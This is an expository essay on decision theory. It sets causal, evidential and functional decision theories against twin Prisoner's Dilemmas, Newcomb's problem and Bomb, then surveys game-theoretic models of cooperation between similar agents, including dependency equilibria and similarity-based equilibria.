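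Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine anything impossible. When they ask what would happen if you took one box, they suppose that your decision function also returns "one box". This works in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor can make mistakes. It is harder with exact twins, such as Twinky and her clone. If Twinky's function returns "silent" and the clone still confesses, the same function has returned two outputs for the same input. A causal theorist can instead imagine a glitch in Twinky's brain alone. Confessing is then still better for her whatever the clone does, but the imagined silence no longer comes from her reasoning.

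### 2. The clone's choice does not depend on hers

The clone is in another cell, and nothing Twinky does can affect her. Schwarz argues the point further with a case in which a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. According to FDT, the man should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the man is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. But Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

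Defenders of FDT agree that Twinky has no causal influence on her clone, but deny that only causal influence counts. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a defence from July 2026, argues that the dispute does not depend on whether the other choice lies in the past. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs its algorithm only after the agent has chosen, without looking at the choice. The algorithm gives the same answer whether it runs early or late. A causal reasoner accepts this, but still treats the answer as independent of its own choice. A causal theorist would also reason the same way about Twinky's clone if the clone were going to decide tomorrow.

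A case in the comments on Schwarz's article shows how treating the choices as independent can lead to a bad result. A reader asked about an aircraft with three identical autopilots that vote on what to do, and Schwarz adapted the example to three human pilots who reason from the same data. They should fly on unless cosmic rays have damaged one of them, in which case they should divert. One pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and they will disagree only if something has gone wrong. A causal reasoner therefore votes to divert, and because the other two reason the same way, the plane diverts on every flight. Evidential reasoners vote to fly on. Schwarz found this perplexing and remarked that it seems to be a Newcomb-type problem that is relatively easy to set up. The case shows that Twinky's kind of problem can arise without clones or uncanny predictors, but it doesn't show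 that she should resist the temptation to confess, because the pilots all want the same thing.

### 3. Some situations reward irrational people

If Twinky and her clone were irrational and stayed silent, they would each serve one year instead of five. Schwarz regards this as a familiar kind of situation in which irrational people do better, not as evidence that silence is rational. For example, a bully who spares only people with false beliefs gives them an advantage without making their beliefs reasonable.

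Soares accepts that some problems are unfair in this way. A predictor could pay $1,000,000 to everyone it believes follows FDT, or to everyone it believes follows CDT, and neither payment would be evidence of which theory is right. But he argues that Newcomb's problem rewards acts, whatever theory leads to them. The same is true of Twinky's case, where any pair of clones who stay silent will serve one year, whatever their reasons. He asks how we could criticise any choice if it is unfair to criticise the one CDT recommends here.

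Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma. Schwarz replies that the original dispute returns as a dispute over what "depends" means. A causal theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payout also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent does not control. By the same standard, Twinky's dilemma is unfair, because her prison sentence also depends on her clone. An evidential theorist can read "depends" in a third way that often makes EDT do best. Nobody has yet found a definition of fairness that all three would accept.

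### 4. Cooperators end up better off

One objection to causal decision theory is that causal reasoners do worse in these games than people who reason differently. Pairs of clones who stay silent serve a fifth as long as pairs who confess, and people who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million dollars.

The answer depends on whom we compare. Schwarz points out that if two people are in the same predicament, the one who follows CDT does better. With transparent boxes, taking both yields an extra $1,000 whether or not the million is there. In Twinky's case, confessing saves her one year in prison if her clone stays silent and five if her clone confesses. FDT agents do better only if we also count their tendency to end up in better predicaments. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a long life should count this, and that FDT might serve purely selfish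 agents better than CDT over a lifetime. He still prefers to judge a theory by its results across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, though he concedes he can't prove this is the better test.

Schwarz also argues that FDT agents have worse lives than CDT agents in some cases. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, while CDT recommends that he not. Some readers objected that the father's choice could not have been the same, or that the example gives the FDT agent worse options than the CDT agent. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same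 choice. It is hard to say who is right without a worked-out account of FDT's counterfactuals.

Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed a more exact measure of success in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2019 post by the philosopher William MacAskill. Demski would score each policy by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. UDT then does best by definition, at least for a single agent facing chance and predictors. But Demski says the measure does not deal with games between several players or uncertainty about logical facts. Twinky's problem involves both, so his measure does not settle it.

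### 5. A causal reasoner would choose to stop being one

According to Demski, a causal reasoner that could choose a procedure for its future decisions would often choose FDT over CDT, judging the choice entirely by its effects, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. Topper adds that a causal reasoner may have to give something up to bind itself, which is odd because binding itself leaves it with fewer options. An FDT agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do.

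However, a causal reasoner has reason to change itself only if the change will have good effects. Soares and Fallenstein observed that an agent about to be copied should rewrite itself to cooperate, but Twinky gains nothing by doing so if her clone already exists. CDT therefore recommends becoming a hybrid that cooperates with copies made after the rewrite and defects against those made before it.

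### A good act, or a good program to install?

Even where CDT does recommend the change, a causal theorist can say that the new procedure is worth having although some of the acts it produces are irrational. MacAskill thinks that defenders of FDT overlook this distinction. A theory can state what makes an act right without being a good method for choosing acts. In chess, for example, checkmate decides who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate.

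On MacAskill's reading, CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that people who run FDT get more utility over their lives. That would make FDT a decision procedure rather than a rival to the other two. It would also be unlikely to be the best procedure, because which procedure is best depends on the world. If a society burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, we should hope that our children followed something else. In any society, people do better with rough heuristics than with any of these formulas.

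MacAskill proposes global CDT, which applies CDT to everything, including acts, characters, rules and dispositions. It implies that defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He says this would be the right sort of person to be if the dilemmas recur, if past cooperation brings new opportunities, or if other people can tell what sort of person you are. In each case the disposition to cooperate has good effects, but a single game between twins without contact excludes all three. In that game, global CDT gives Twinky no more reason to be a cooperator than to cooperate, unless she acquired her disposition before the cloning.

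Demski replies that we could also apply global CDT to the output of an algorithm on a given input. If changing this output changes what every copy does, the best output for Twinky's algorithm is silence. But a causal theorist would deny that the outputs change together.

Schwarz suggests that we could instead build agents who cooperate by changing what they care about. If Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, she should minimise the total. When the clone is silent, Twinky's silence reduces the total from ten years to two. When the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is therefore never worse, even for a causal reasoner. Theorists exclude such changes to the payoffs when they ask about the dilemma itself, but the suggestion still weakens one argument for FDT. If evolution favoured people who cooperate, it may have done so by giving them concern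 for others rather than a different decision theory.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which FDT seems to recommend a disastrous act. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor, whose error rate is one in a trillion trillion, left a note saying that it predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

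According to MacAskill, FDT tells the agent to take the left box. People with that policy almost always find no bomb there and save $100. Their risk of burning to death is one in 10²⁴, so the policy is worthwhile for anyone who would pay at most about $10²⁶ to avoid such a death. But this agent can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of its situation and of the outcome of each act to choose the act with the highest payoff. CDT and EDT both tell the agent to pay the $100.

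Demski compares someone who rejects the policy on seeing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison is imperfect, because the gambler has already placed the bet and the agent can still take the other box. Another commenter pointed out that the right choice depends on what the simulation saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when it holds a bomb, so an agent following UDT would also pay for the right box. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. The simulation's choice will determine whether the real agent faces a bomb. The commenter conceded that someone who cares only about their own survival could still reasonably take the right box.

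*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes the recommendation seem less strange by replacing the predictor with a ransomware gang. The gang encrypts a company's data only if it expects the company to pay, because it loses out by attacking a company that refuses. A company that always refuses is therefore attacked only when the gang predicts wrongly, and it must then accept the loss. This is a sensible policy against extortion, but MacAskill's predictor isn't trying to extort anyone, and the analogy does not explain why the last person in the universe should stick to the policy.

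Critics on discussion forums have kept producing cases of this kind. In one from 2026, a predictor wakes a sleeper only if it expects the sleeper to cut off their own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Sleepers who would do so are more likely to be woken, so FDT tells them to cut off the leg even though they have already been awake for thirty years.

These cases are awkward for FDT, but they are not objections to cooperating with a copy, because they all rely on FDT not updating on what the agent has observed. Twinky has not observed her clone's choice, so Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply to her. An agent who followed evidential decision theory, or a version of FDT that did update, would avoid the bomb and still cooperate with a twin.

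### A theory of commitment

Another proposal from July 2026 keeps FDT's recommendations but gives up the claim that the recommended acts are rational. Everyone agrees that a person who expects a near-perfect predictor to consider blackmailing them should commit in advance to refusing, if they can. The proposal generalises this to a single commitment, made now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then cover which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would cover which choices we should commit to in advance, even if they are irrational when we make them.

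On this reading, someone who sees the bomb and takes the left box understands what will happen but is keeping to a plan that was good when they made it. The philosopher David Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out intentions that were worth forming, even when doing so leaves the agent worse off. Whether people can bind themselves this firmly by an act of will is a psychological question, and the proposal leaves open the possibility that nobody can do it with their life at stake.

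The commitment reading deals well with blackmail, Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent boxes, where the agent is tempted to abandon a good policy after learning something. It is less helpful in Twinky's case. Before she commits to silence, she must decide whether doing so would mean that her clone makes a similar commitment. If she reasons causally and the clone already exists, she will conclude that it wouldn't, so she has no reason to commit. Supporters of the proposal recognise that it still needs either EDT or an account of logical counterfactuals to deal with such cases.

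### Success in a population

Topper tried to move the debate beyond intuitions by having the theories compete in a simulated population. The players met in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs of 10 for defecting alone, 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone. Of the 10,000 agents, a third always defected, as causal reasoners would, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before each game, every agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. Topper assumed that two FDT agents who received the same signal would make the same choice. With these numbers, the FDT agents calculated that they should cooperate only when the signal identified the other player as an FDT agent.

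Topper's equations for the first generation give the following average payoffs.

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT agent** | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| **Defector** | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In each generation, the program paired the agents at random 100 times. It then copied 1 per cent of them, favouring high scorers, removed 1 per cent, favouring low scorers, and changed the type of 0.1 per cent at random. FDT agents came to dominate the population. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When defectors began with a large majority, FDT agents still took over, but only because mutation kept adding to their numbers. Without mutation, defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. When the signal was 60 per cent accurate or less, FDT agents always defected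 and did no better than defectors. They began to dominate at around 65 per cent accuracy.

The table shows that FDT agents get their advantage from meeting each other. Against both of the other types, they do slightly worse than defectors because they sometimes mistake another type for FDT. Any agent with the rule "cooperate if the signal says FDT, otherwise defect" would have earned the same payoffs without considering any counterfactuals. Topper also left out EDT, the other theory that recommends cooperating with a twin, so the simulation can't show whether FDT has an advantage over it.

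The simulation shows that agents who recognise their own kind and cooperate with them can displace agents who always defect. Schwarz had already accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this was the right test of a decision theory. Selection favours types of agent, and a type can spread even if each of its members would have gained by acting differently in a particular game. A defender of FDT will say that the type's success is what matters, but the simulation cannot settle this because Topper chose to measure success by type.

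### Is there a fact about what the clone would do?

MacAskill also doubts that FDT's counterfactuals have definite answers. When he tries to imagine a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines one with radically different laws of nature, not one that differs only in what a few calculators display. He then describes a foreign calculator that is like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if it means the opposite there. MacAskill concludes that physical facts don't determine whether two machines run the same algorithm, and so don't determine what FDT recommends.

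Demski agrees that lacking an account of logical counterfactuals is a serious problem, but doubts that any other theory can avoid it in the end. He notes that CDT also takes its causal diagram as given. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers a practical way around the problem. The two calculators match once we relabel their outputs, and that is all an agent needs to know. An agent should look for processes that match its own decisions in this way, test each match, and estimate how likely it is to be real. It should depart from CDT only if it expects to gain by relying on the match. This approach is easiest to apply when the other process is a clone of the agent.

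This makes FDT easier to apply, but it will not persuade a causal theorist. Testing can show that Twinky and her clone always choose alike, but not that the clone would have stayed silent if Twinky had. *Pragmatic FDT* assumes that an agent who settles its own decision also settles the matching one. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence from 2025, maintains that one-boxing must be right if we assume that the agent and the predictor are subjunctively dependent on the same procedure. A causal theorist can accept that both run the same procedure and still deny that this kind of dependence should guide a choice.

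### Three different disagreements

Evidence could settle some of this dispute, including whether two players reason alike, how well people can recognise a cooperator, whether they can bind themselves to cooperate by resolving to do so, and which dispositions benefit the people who have them in practice. In Twinky's case, though, the two sides already agree on the facts. Both expect the clones to make the same choice, and both know that two clones who stay silent will serve less time than two who confess.

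The causal theorist and the functional theorist disagree about what the clone would do if Twinky stayed silent. The causal theorist holds the clone's choice fixed, while the functional theorist lets it change with Twinky's. An evidential theorist doesn't need to settle this, and recommends silence because it would be evidence that the clone stays silent too. More evidence about the clones will not settle which of these ways of comparing the options should guide Twinky's choice.

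The dispute over Bomb is largely about the word "rational". Both sides can agree that taking the left box kills this agent, and that the policy of taking it has almost always worked out well. According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, critics judge the branch, while defenders judge the policy. The paper, itself a defence, questions whether the word "rational" can settle which side is right.

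 The same defence doubts that the word "rational" can settle which of them is right.

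## How alike must the players be?

Exact copies are rare outside thought experiments. Rivals who merely resemble each other will sometimes choose differently, and then the one who cooperates gets the worst payoff. Anyone who accepts likeness as a reason to cooperate therefore needs to know how much likeness is enough. The answer depends largely on the payoffs, but also on what the other player does when it does not choose alike and on where the likeness comes from.

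### The break-even match probability

Suppose a player believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability q, whichever choice it makes. This q is the match probability. Cooperating then brings R with probability q and S otherwise, while defecting brings P with probability q and T otherwise. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

qR + (1 − q)S > qP + (1 − q)T,

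which rearranges to q(R − P) > (1 − q)(T − S), and so to

q > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

By cooperating, a player gains R − P if the choices match and loses T − S if they differ. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 2 and the loss is 5, so q must exceed 5/7, or about 0.71. For Lewis's million-dollar payoffs, the formula gives the earlier threshold of 0.5005. The threshold is above one half in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S.

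The words "whichever choice it makes" are essential. Suppose two players have each defected in 95 per cent of their past games, independently of each other. Their choices have matched about 90 per cent of the time, well above 5/7. But if one of them now cooperates, the other has only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. A player therefore needs two probabilities instead of one overall matching rate. These are u, the probability that the other cooperates if the player cooperates, and v, the probability that the other cooperates if the player defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3u and defecting has one of 4v + 1. If v is one half or more, no value of u makes cooperating the better choice, because the other player is likely enough to cooperate anyway that exploiting it is at least as good.

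### What the other player does when it does not follow

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) instead describe likeness as a probability, b. They devised their model to capture how language models reasoned in their tests, but it applies to any players in a symmetric game. Both players start from the same strategy, and one considers switching. The other makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps the original strategy. If neither player would gain by switching on these terms, the pair is in a b-similarity equilibrium. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players are exact copies and must settle on whichever common strategy is best for them.

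In this example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If one player considers switching, the other makes the same switch with probability b. A player who switches from mutual defection therefore gets 3b on average. This is more than 1 when b is above 1/3, so mutual defection is then unstable. A player who switches from mutual cooperation gets 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4b on average. This is no better than 3 when b is at least 1/2, so mutual cooperation is then stable.

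It may seem odd that one model requires a likeness of 0.71 and the other only 0.33 or 0.5. The numbers measure different things. A partner who stays put may still match a player's choice, so the probability of copying is lower than the probability of matching. The two models also differ about what happens when the other player does not copy. To compare them, let s be the probability that the other player's choice follows this player's, and let c be the probability that it cooperates when it does not follow. Cooperating then pays when

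s(R − P) > (1 − s) × [c(T − R) + (1 − c)(P − S)].

The left side is the gain when both players cooperate instead of defecting, and the right side is what a player loses by cooperating when the other player's choice is fixed. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the inequality simplifies to s > (1 + c)/(3 + c).

| When the other player does not copy, it … | Probability of copying needed |
|---|---|
| defects | above 1/3 |
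| cooperates or defects with equal probability | above 3/7 (about 0.43) |
| cooperates | above 1/2 |

The middle row is equivalent to the match-probability model, because a partner who copies three times in seven and otherwise tosses a coin will match this player's choice five times in seven. The top and bottom rows are Kundu and colleagues' two cases. The copying threshold rises down the table because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. With Kundu and colleagues' own payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting gains 1 against either, so the copying threshold is 1/2 in every row and the matching threshold is 3/4.

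The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 apply only if players must switch outright. The full definition also lets them randomise, which moves both thresholds. Suppose one of two cooperators considers defecting once in a hundred games. If the other copies this policy but draws its own random numbers, the two will almost never defect in the same game. The first player gains 2 when it defects alone and loses 3 when the other does, which happens b times as often, so it is tempted to defect unless b is at least 2/3. Similarly, two defectors will want to cooperate occasionally once b exceeds 1/4, since a player loses 1 when it cooperates alone and gains 4 when the other does. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both players to cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the players become more alike and is 2/3 when b is one half.

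Similarity helps more in the Stag Hunt, where nobody is tempted to abandon a partner who is hunting stag. With payoffs of 4 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, hunting stag together is stable for every b, and hunting hare is no longer stable once b exceeds 3/4. But some games have no b-similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues construct such a game with three actions, in which players are always tempted to switch from one action to the next in a cycle, so no common strategy is stable for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

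### Larger groups

A given likeness between pairs of players guarantees less as the group grows. If each of the others copies one player's switch with probability b, independently of the rest, all of them copy it with probability b^(n − 1) in a group of n. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a b-similarity equilibrium, no player falls short of the best common result by more than 1 − b^(n − 1) times the range between its highest and lowest possible payoffs. When b is 0.9, this limit is 10 per cent of the range for two players, 19 per cent for three, 61 per cent for ten and 86 per cent for twenty.

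These are limits on how bad an equilibrium can be, and many games have better equilibria than the limits guarantee. In a public goods game, for example, each player can contribute one unit to a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among everyone. Full contribution is the only equilibrium when b exceeds 1/2 with three players or about 0.63 with ten, and the threshold never rises above 2/3 however large the group. This is because each contribution does some good even if a few players defect. Bob Wolf's button game requires a much higher b, because the twenty players get $1,000 each only if all of them refrain from pressing. If everyone is about to press, refraining is worth $1,000 × b^19, so b must exceed about 0.89 for refraining to beat the sure $100 from pressing. With two players, b would only need to exceed 0.1.

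The assumption that each of the others copies a player's choice independently makes a large difference here. If twenty people share a single line of reasoning that leads all of them or none of them to refrain, cooperation is no harder to achieve than between two. But if each person's resemblance to the player is separate, any of the other nineteen might choose differently.

### Which correlations count

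Evidential and FDT reasoners can both use these formulas, but an evidential reasoner enters the whole correlation, while an FDT reasoner enters only the part due to shared reasoning.

In a hypothetical country, people in half the towns are brought up to be generous and cooperate 95 per cent of the time, while people in the other half cooperate 5 per cent of the time. Two strangers from the same town are paired and decide independently, so their choices match about 90 per cent of the time. An evidential reasoner who does not know which kind of town it comes from values cooperating at about 2.7 and defecting at about 1.4, so it cooperates. An FDT reasoner reasons that the other player's upbringing would have been the same whatever its own decision function returned. It therefore gives the other player an even chance of cooperating either way, values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, and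 defects.

The correlation can also come partly from shared reasoning and partly from common background. Suppose two players' choices match 80 per cent of the time, whichever choice one of them makes. One player's cooperation then raises the probability that the other cooperates from 0.2 to 0.8, a difference of 0.6, which is more than the 3/7 required for cooperation. If only half of this difference comes from shared reasoning, an FDT reasoner counts 0.3, which is less than 3/7, and defects.

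In practice, the theories may disagree less often than these examples suggest. An evidential reasoner who knows it comes from a generous town already expects its partner to cooperate 95 per cent of the time. It learns nothing more about the partner by cooperating, so it defects too. The smoking lesion example has the same weakness. Once players know their own inclinations, a correlation that works only through those inclinations disappears, leaving only the correlation due to reasoning they have not yet finished. But people and governments do not know their own inclinations perfectly, and FDT offers no way to measure how much of an observed match comes from shared reasoning.

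### Beliefs that are in equilibrium together

So far, each player has estimated how its own choice is connected with the other's. An equilibrium concept must also make the two estimates consistent. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) does this by dropping Nash equilibrium's assumption that each player regards the other's choice as independent of its own. Spohn first had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted it made sense.

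Spohn starts with a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of the players' choices. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if each player does as well as possible, given what its own choice implies about the other's. More exactly, any act with positive probability must have at least as high a conditional expected payoff as every alternative. The following is one such distribution for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

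| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| **Ann defects** | 2/14 | 5/14 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 5/7. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 2/7. Her expected payoff is 15/7 either way, so a match probability of 5/7 is the break-even point, and she has no reason to change. The same is true for Bob.

This is one of a continuous family of equilibria that runs from certain mutual defection to certain mutual cooperation. The definition needs refining at the two ends. If both players are certain to cooperate, for example, defecting has probability zero, so the payoff conditional on defecting is undefined. Spohn therefore considers a sequence of distributions that give every outcome at least a small probability, and lets the small probabilities shrink to zero. Mutual cooperation qualifies as an equilibrium because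 one can choose a sequence in which a player who defects is very likely to meet a defector. Mutual defection also qualifies, as does every Nash equilibrium of every two-person game.

The better-known correlated equilibrium, introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann, also allows the players' choices to be connected, but it does not lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player its part. Each player then considers whether it would do better by disobeying while the other obeys, and a player told to cooperate would always do better by defecting. In a dependency equilibrium, by contrast, each player expects the other's choice to differ if its own does.

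Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, a longer manuscript, prove that in equilibrium each player expects at least the payoff it can guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is the payoff for mutual defection, so one player cannot be certain to cooperate while the other is certain to defect. Equilibria can still be unequal. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, there is one in which Ann cooperates a third of the time and Bob two thirds of the time. Ann expects 2 and Bob expects 1, no more than he could have secured by defecting. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, trace both families of equilibria as curves in the space of possible distributions. Their definition also allows an equilibrium in which one player is certain to cooperate and the other is certain to defect, but only because the sequences used to approximate an equilibrium need not consist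 of real probability distributions.

Rational players may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Spohn and colleagues prove that if an outcome is at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium, then it is also a dependency equilibrium. Individual rationality, as they understand it, therefore never rules out such an improvement, but the theory also permits mutual defection. They suggest that players should also follow a rule of choosing an equilibrium where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rule is enough to lead to cooperation if the players want a symmetric result. They leave open the general problem of choosing among equilibria and acknowledge that it is more pressing for dependency equilibria than for Nash equilibria.

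The obvious objection is that these equilibria seem to require Ann's and Bob's choices to influence each other. Spohn answers that the choices can be correlated through a common cause. A person's act is caused by a state of mind, including beliefs about the situation, and two people's states of mind can influence each other before either person acts. In the original story, the prisoners worked together for years and had ample opportunity to form connected expectations before the police separated them. They can maintain this connection and cooperate, or break it and defect.

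The answer explains how the correlation could arise without a causal loop, but it gives a causal theorist no reason to take that correlation into account when choosing. The prisoners' shared past is already fixed when they choose, just as the lesion is already present when the smoker decides whether to smoke. Spohn replies by including the agent's own decision-making in the model, so that the agent can consider what else its state of mind has caused. On this view, the agent must ask which state of mind to keep as well as which act is best.

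A common past is also a demanding requirement for players who have never met. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) therefore replaces it with similarity between the players' decision algorithms and situations, which can be treated as an abstract common cause. It also extends the definition of dependency equilibrium to games in which players are uncertain what kind of opponent they face. The concept can then apply to strangers who reason alike, but it again requires deciding when two algorithms are similar enough.

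### When players can see how different they are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) avoid much of the philosophical dispute by focusing on a choice made before the game is played. Two people, called principals, each submit a policy that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Before acting, each policy receives a single noisy measure of how different the two policies are. A policy might be "cooperate if the number is at most 1, otherwise defect". The principals know how the number is produced, and each chooses a policy in the ordinary way, taking the other's as given.

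In one example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each principal submits a threshold for a policy that cooperates unless the number it receives exceeds that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If both principals submit a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so the number never exceeds 1 and both policies always cooperate.

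Suppose one principal tries to exploit the other by lowering its threshold to 0.9, which makes the gap 0.1. Its policy then cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 per cent of the time. The other policy also receives a larger number, so it defects whenever the noise exceeds 0.9, which is 10 per cent of the time. Defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and removes 3 from the other's. The principal therefore gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, and its expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because that widens the gap too. Mutual cooperation is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the principals, and a causal reasoner choosing a policy has no reason to depart from it.

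The result holds only if the number is credible and changes when a policy changes. If the number were the same whatever the principals submitted, the only equilibria would be those of the original game. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, for example when neither policy cooperates even with an exact copy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitably chosen measure of difference can support any outcome in which both players get at least what they can guarantee for themselves, including quite lopsided outcomes. With more natural measures, which are symmetric, lowest for exact copies and uninformative when they are high, the best equilibria in games like this one give both players the same payoff. With a single number, players can therefore achieve much of what programs achieve by reading each other's code, and there may be less room for argument over who gets the better deal.

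Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They made the game harder by replacing the two acts with complicated mathematical functions, so that a network could cooperate to varying degrees and had to learn how. Each player scored −1 under full mutual cooperation and −5 under full mutual defection. The networks took turns adjusting to score as high as possible against the other's current policy.

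In 26 runs that began with random networks, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.3. A policy that rewards similarity helps only against an opponent that does the same, and a random opponent does not. The researchers therefore first trained other networks to do well both against copies of themselves and against randomly generated opponents. In all 28 runs with these networks, this training produced policies that cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defection as it grew. The pairs then trained against each other, and 26 of the 28 settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, somewhat closer to full cooperation than to full defection.

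The experiment shows that learners can maintain similarity-based cooperation, but not that they will discover it. Even the pretrained networks cooperated less once they began to adapt to each other. They had also learned to tell copies from random opponents, which is easier than recognising a competent opponent that is trying to exploit them. The researchers suspected that this was why their networks sometimes cooperated with opponents that were too different.

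### Agents who predict themselves

Both the b-similarity model and the difference score reduce likeness to one number, which somebody must supply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that work out for themselves how their choices are connected. An ordinary learning agent predicts how its environment will respond to its acts, and treats its own decision-making as separate from that environment. The paper's "embedded" agents also predict their own acts. Each agent considers many hypotheses about the world, all of which include the agent itself, and revises their probabilities as it gains experience. If the hypotheses that best explain the evidence contain two agents who behave alike, each agent's choice becomes evidence about the other's.

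Such agents choose as EDT recommends, so in a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma they cooperate once they recognise the opponent as a copy. Agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium when each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and its connection with the others. These beliefs can be mistaken. If two similar agents regard their choices as unconnected, each will find defection best, and neither will discover its mistake by seeing the other defect. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, in which the agents respond to their actual similarities.

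Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come to play approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium, as long as the agents' initial hypotheses include the true description of the world. This condition is hard to meet because each agent's world contains other agents that are reasoning about it. Meulemans and colleagues construct an idealised agent that meets the condition and whose hypotheses include every computable world.

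This idealised agent also has a general reason to expect some likeness. It gives simpler worlds a higher initial probability, and a world whose inhabitants run similar programs takes less information to describe than one in which every program is different. Before seeing any evidence, it therefore expects its own policy to carry some information about the rest of the world, but this may be much less than cooperation requires. In a dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who begins by thinking a match slightly more likely than not is still well below the required probability of 5/7. It would have to raise that probability through experience, which a single game between strangers does not provide.

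### Matching by coincidence

A player can also be confident that the choices will match but wrong about why. Suppose Alice plays against a program that always cooperates. She believes that its choice is linked to hers, so she cooperates, and their choices match. But the program would have cooperated even if she had defected, and she would have received 5 instead of 3. Two human players can make the same mistake. Each may cooperate because they believe their decisions are connected, when either could have changed their mind without the other doing so.

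For players who are not copies, a real connection seems to require at least three things. Their decision theories must be compatible, meaning that both treat likeness as a reason to cooperate or neither does. They need similar ways of forming beliefs, which neither can change alone. And the evidence each has seen must lead them to similar conclusions. Two evidential reasoners may fail to cooperate, for example, if one has read about the other's methods but the other knows nothing about the first's. Even players with a real connection cooperate only if they think it should affect their choice, so two identical causal reasoners both defect.

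Together, these conditions are demanding. If a player is 75 per cent sure of each of the three and treats them as independent, the probability that all three hold is 42 per cent. That is just below the 3/7 (about 43 per cent) that the player needs if the other player would otherwise choose at random, but it is enough if the other would otherwise defect.

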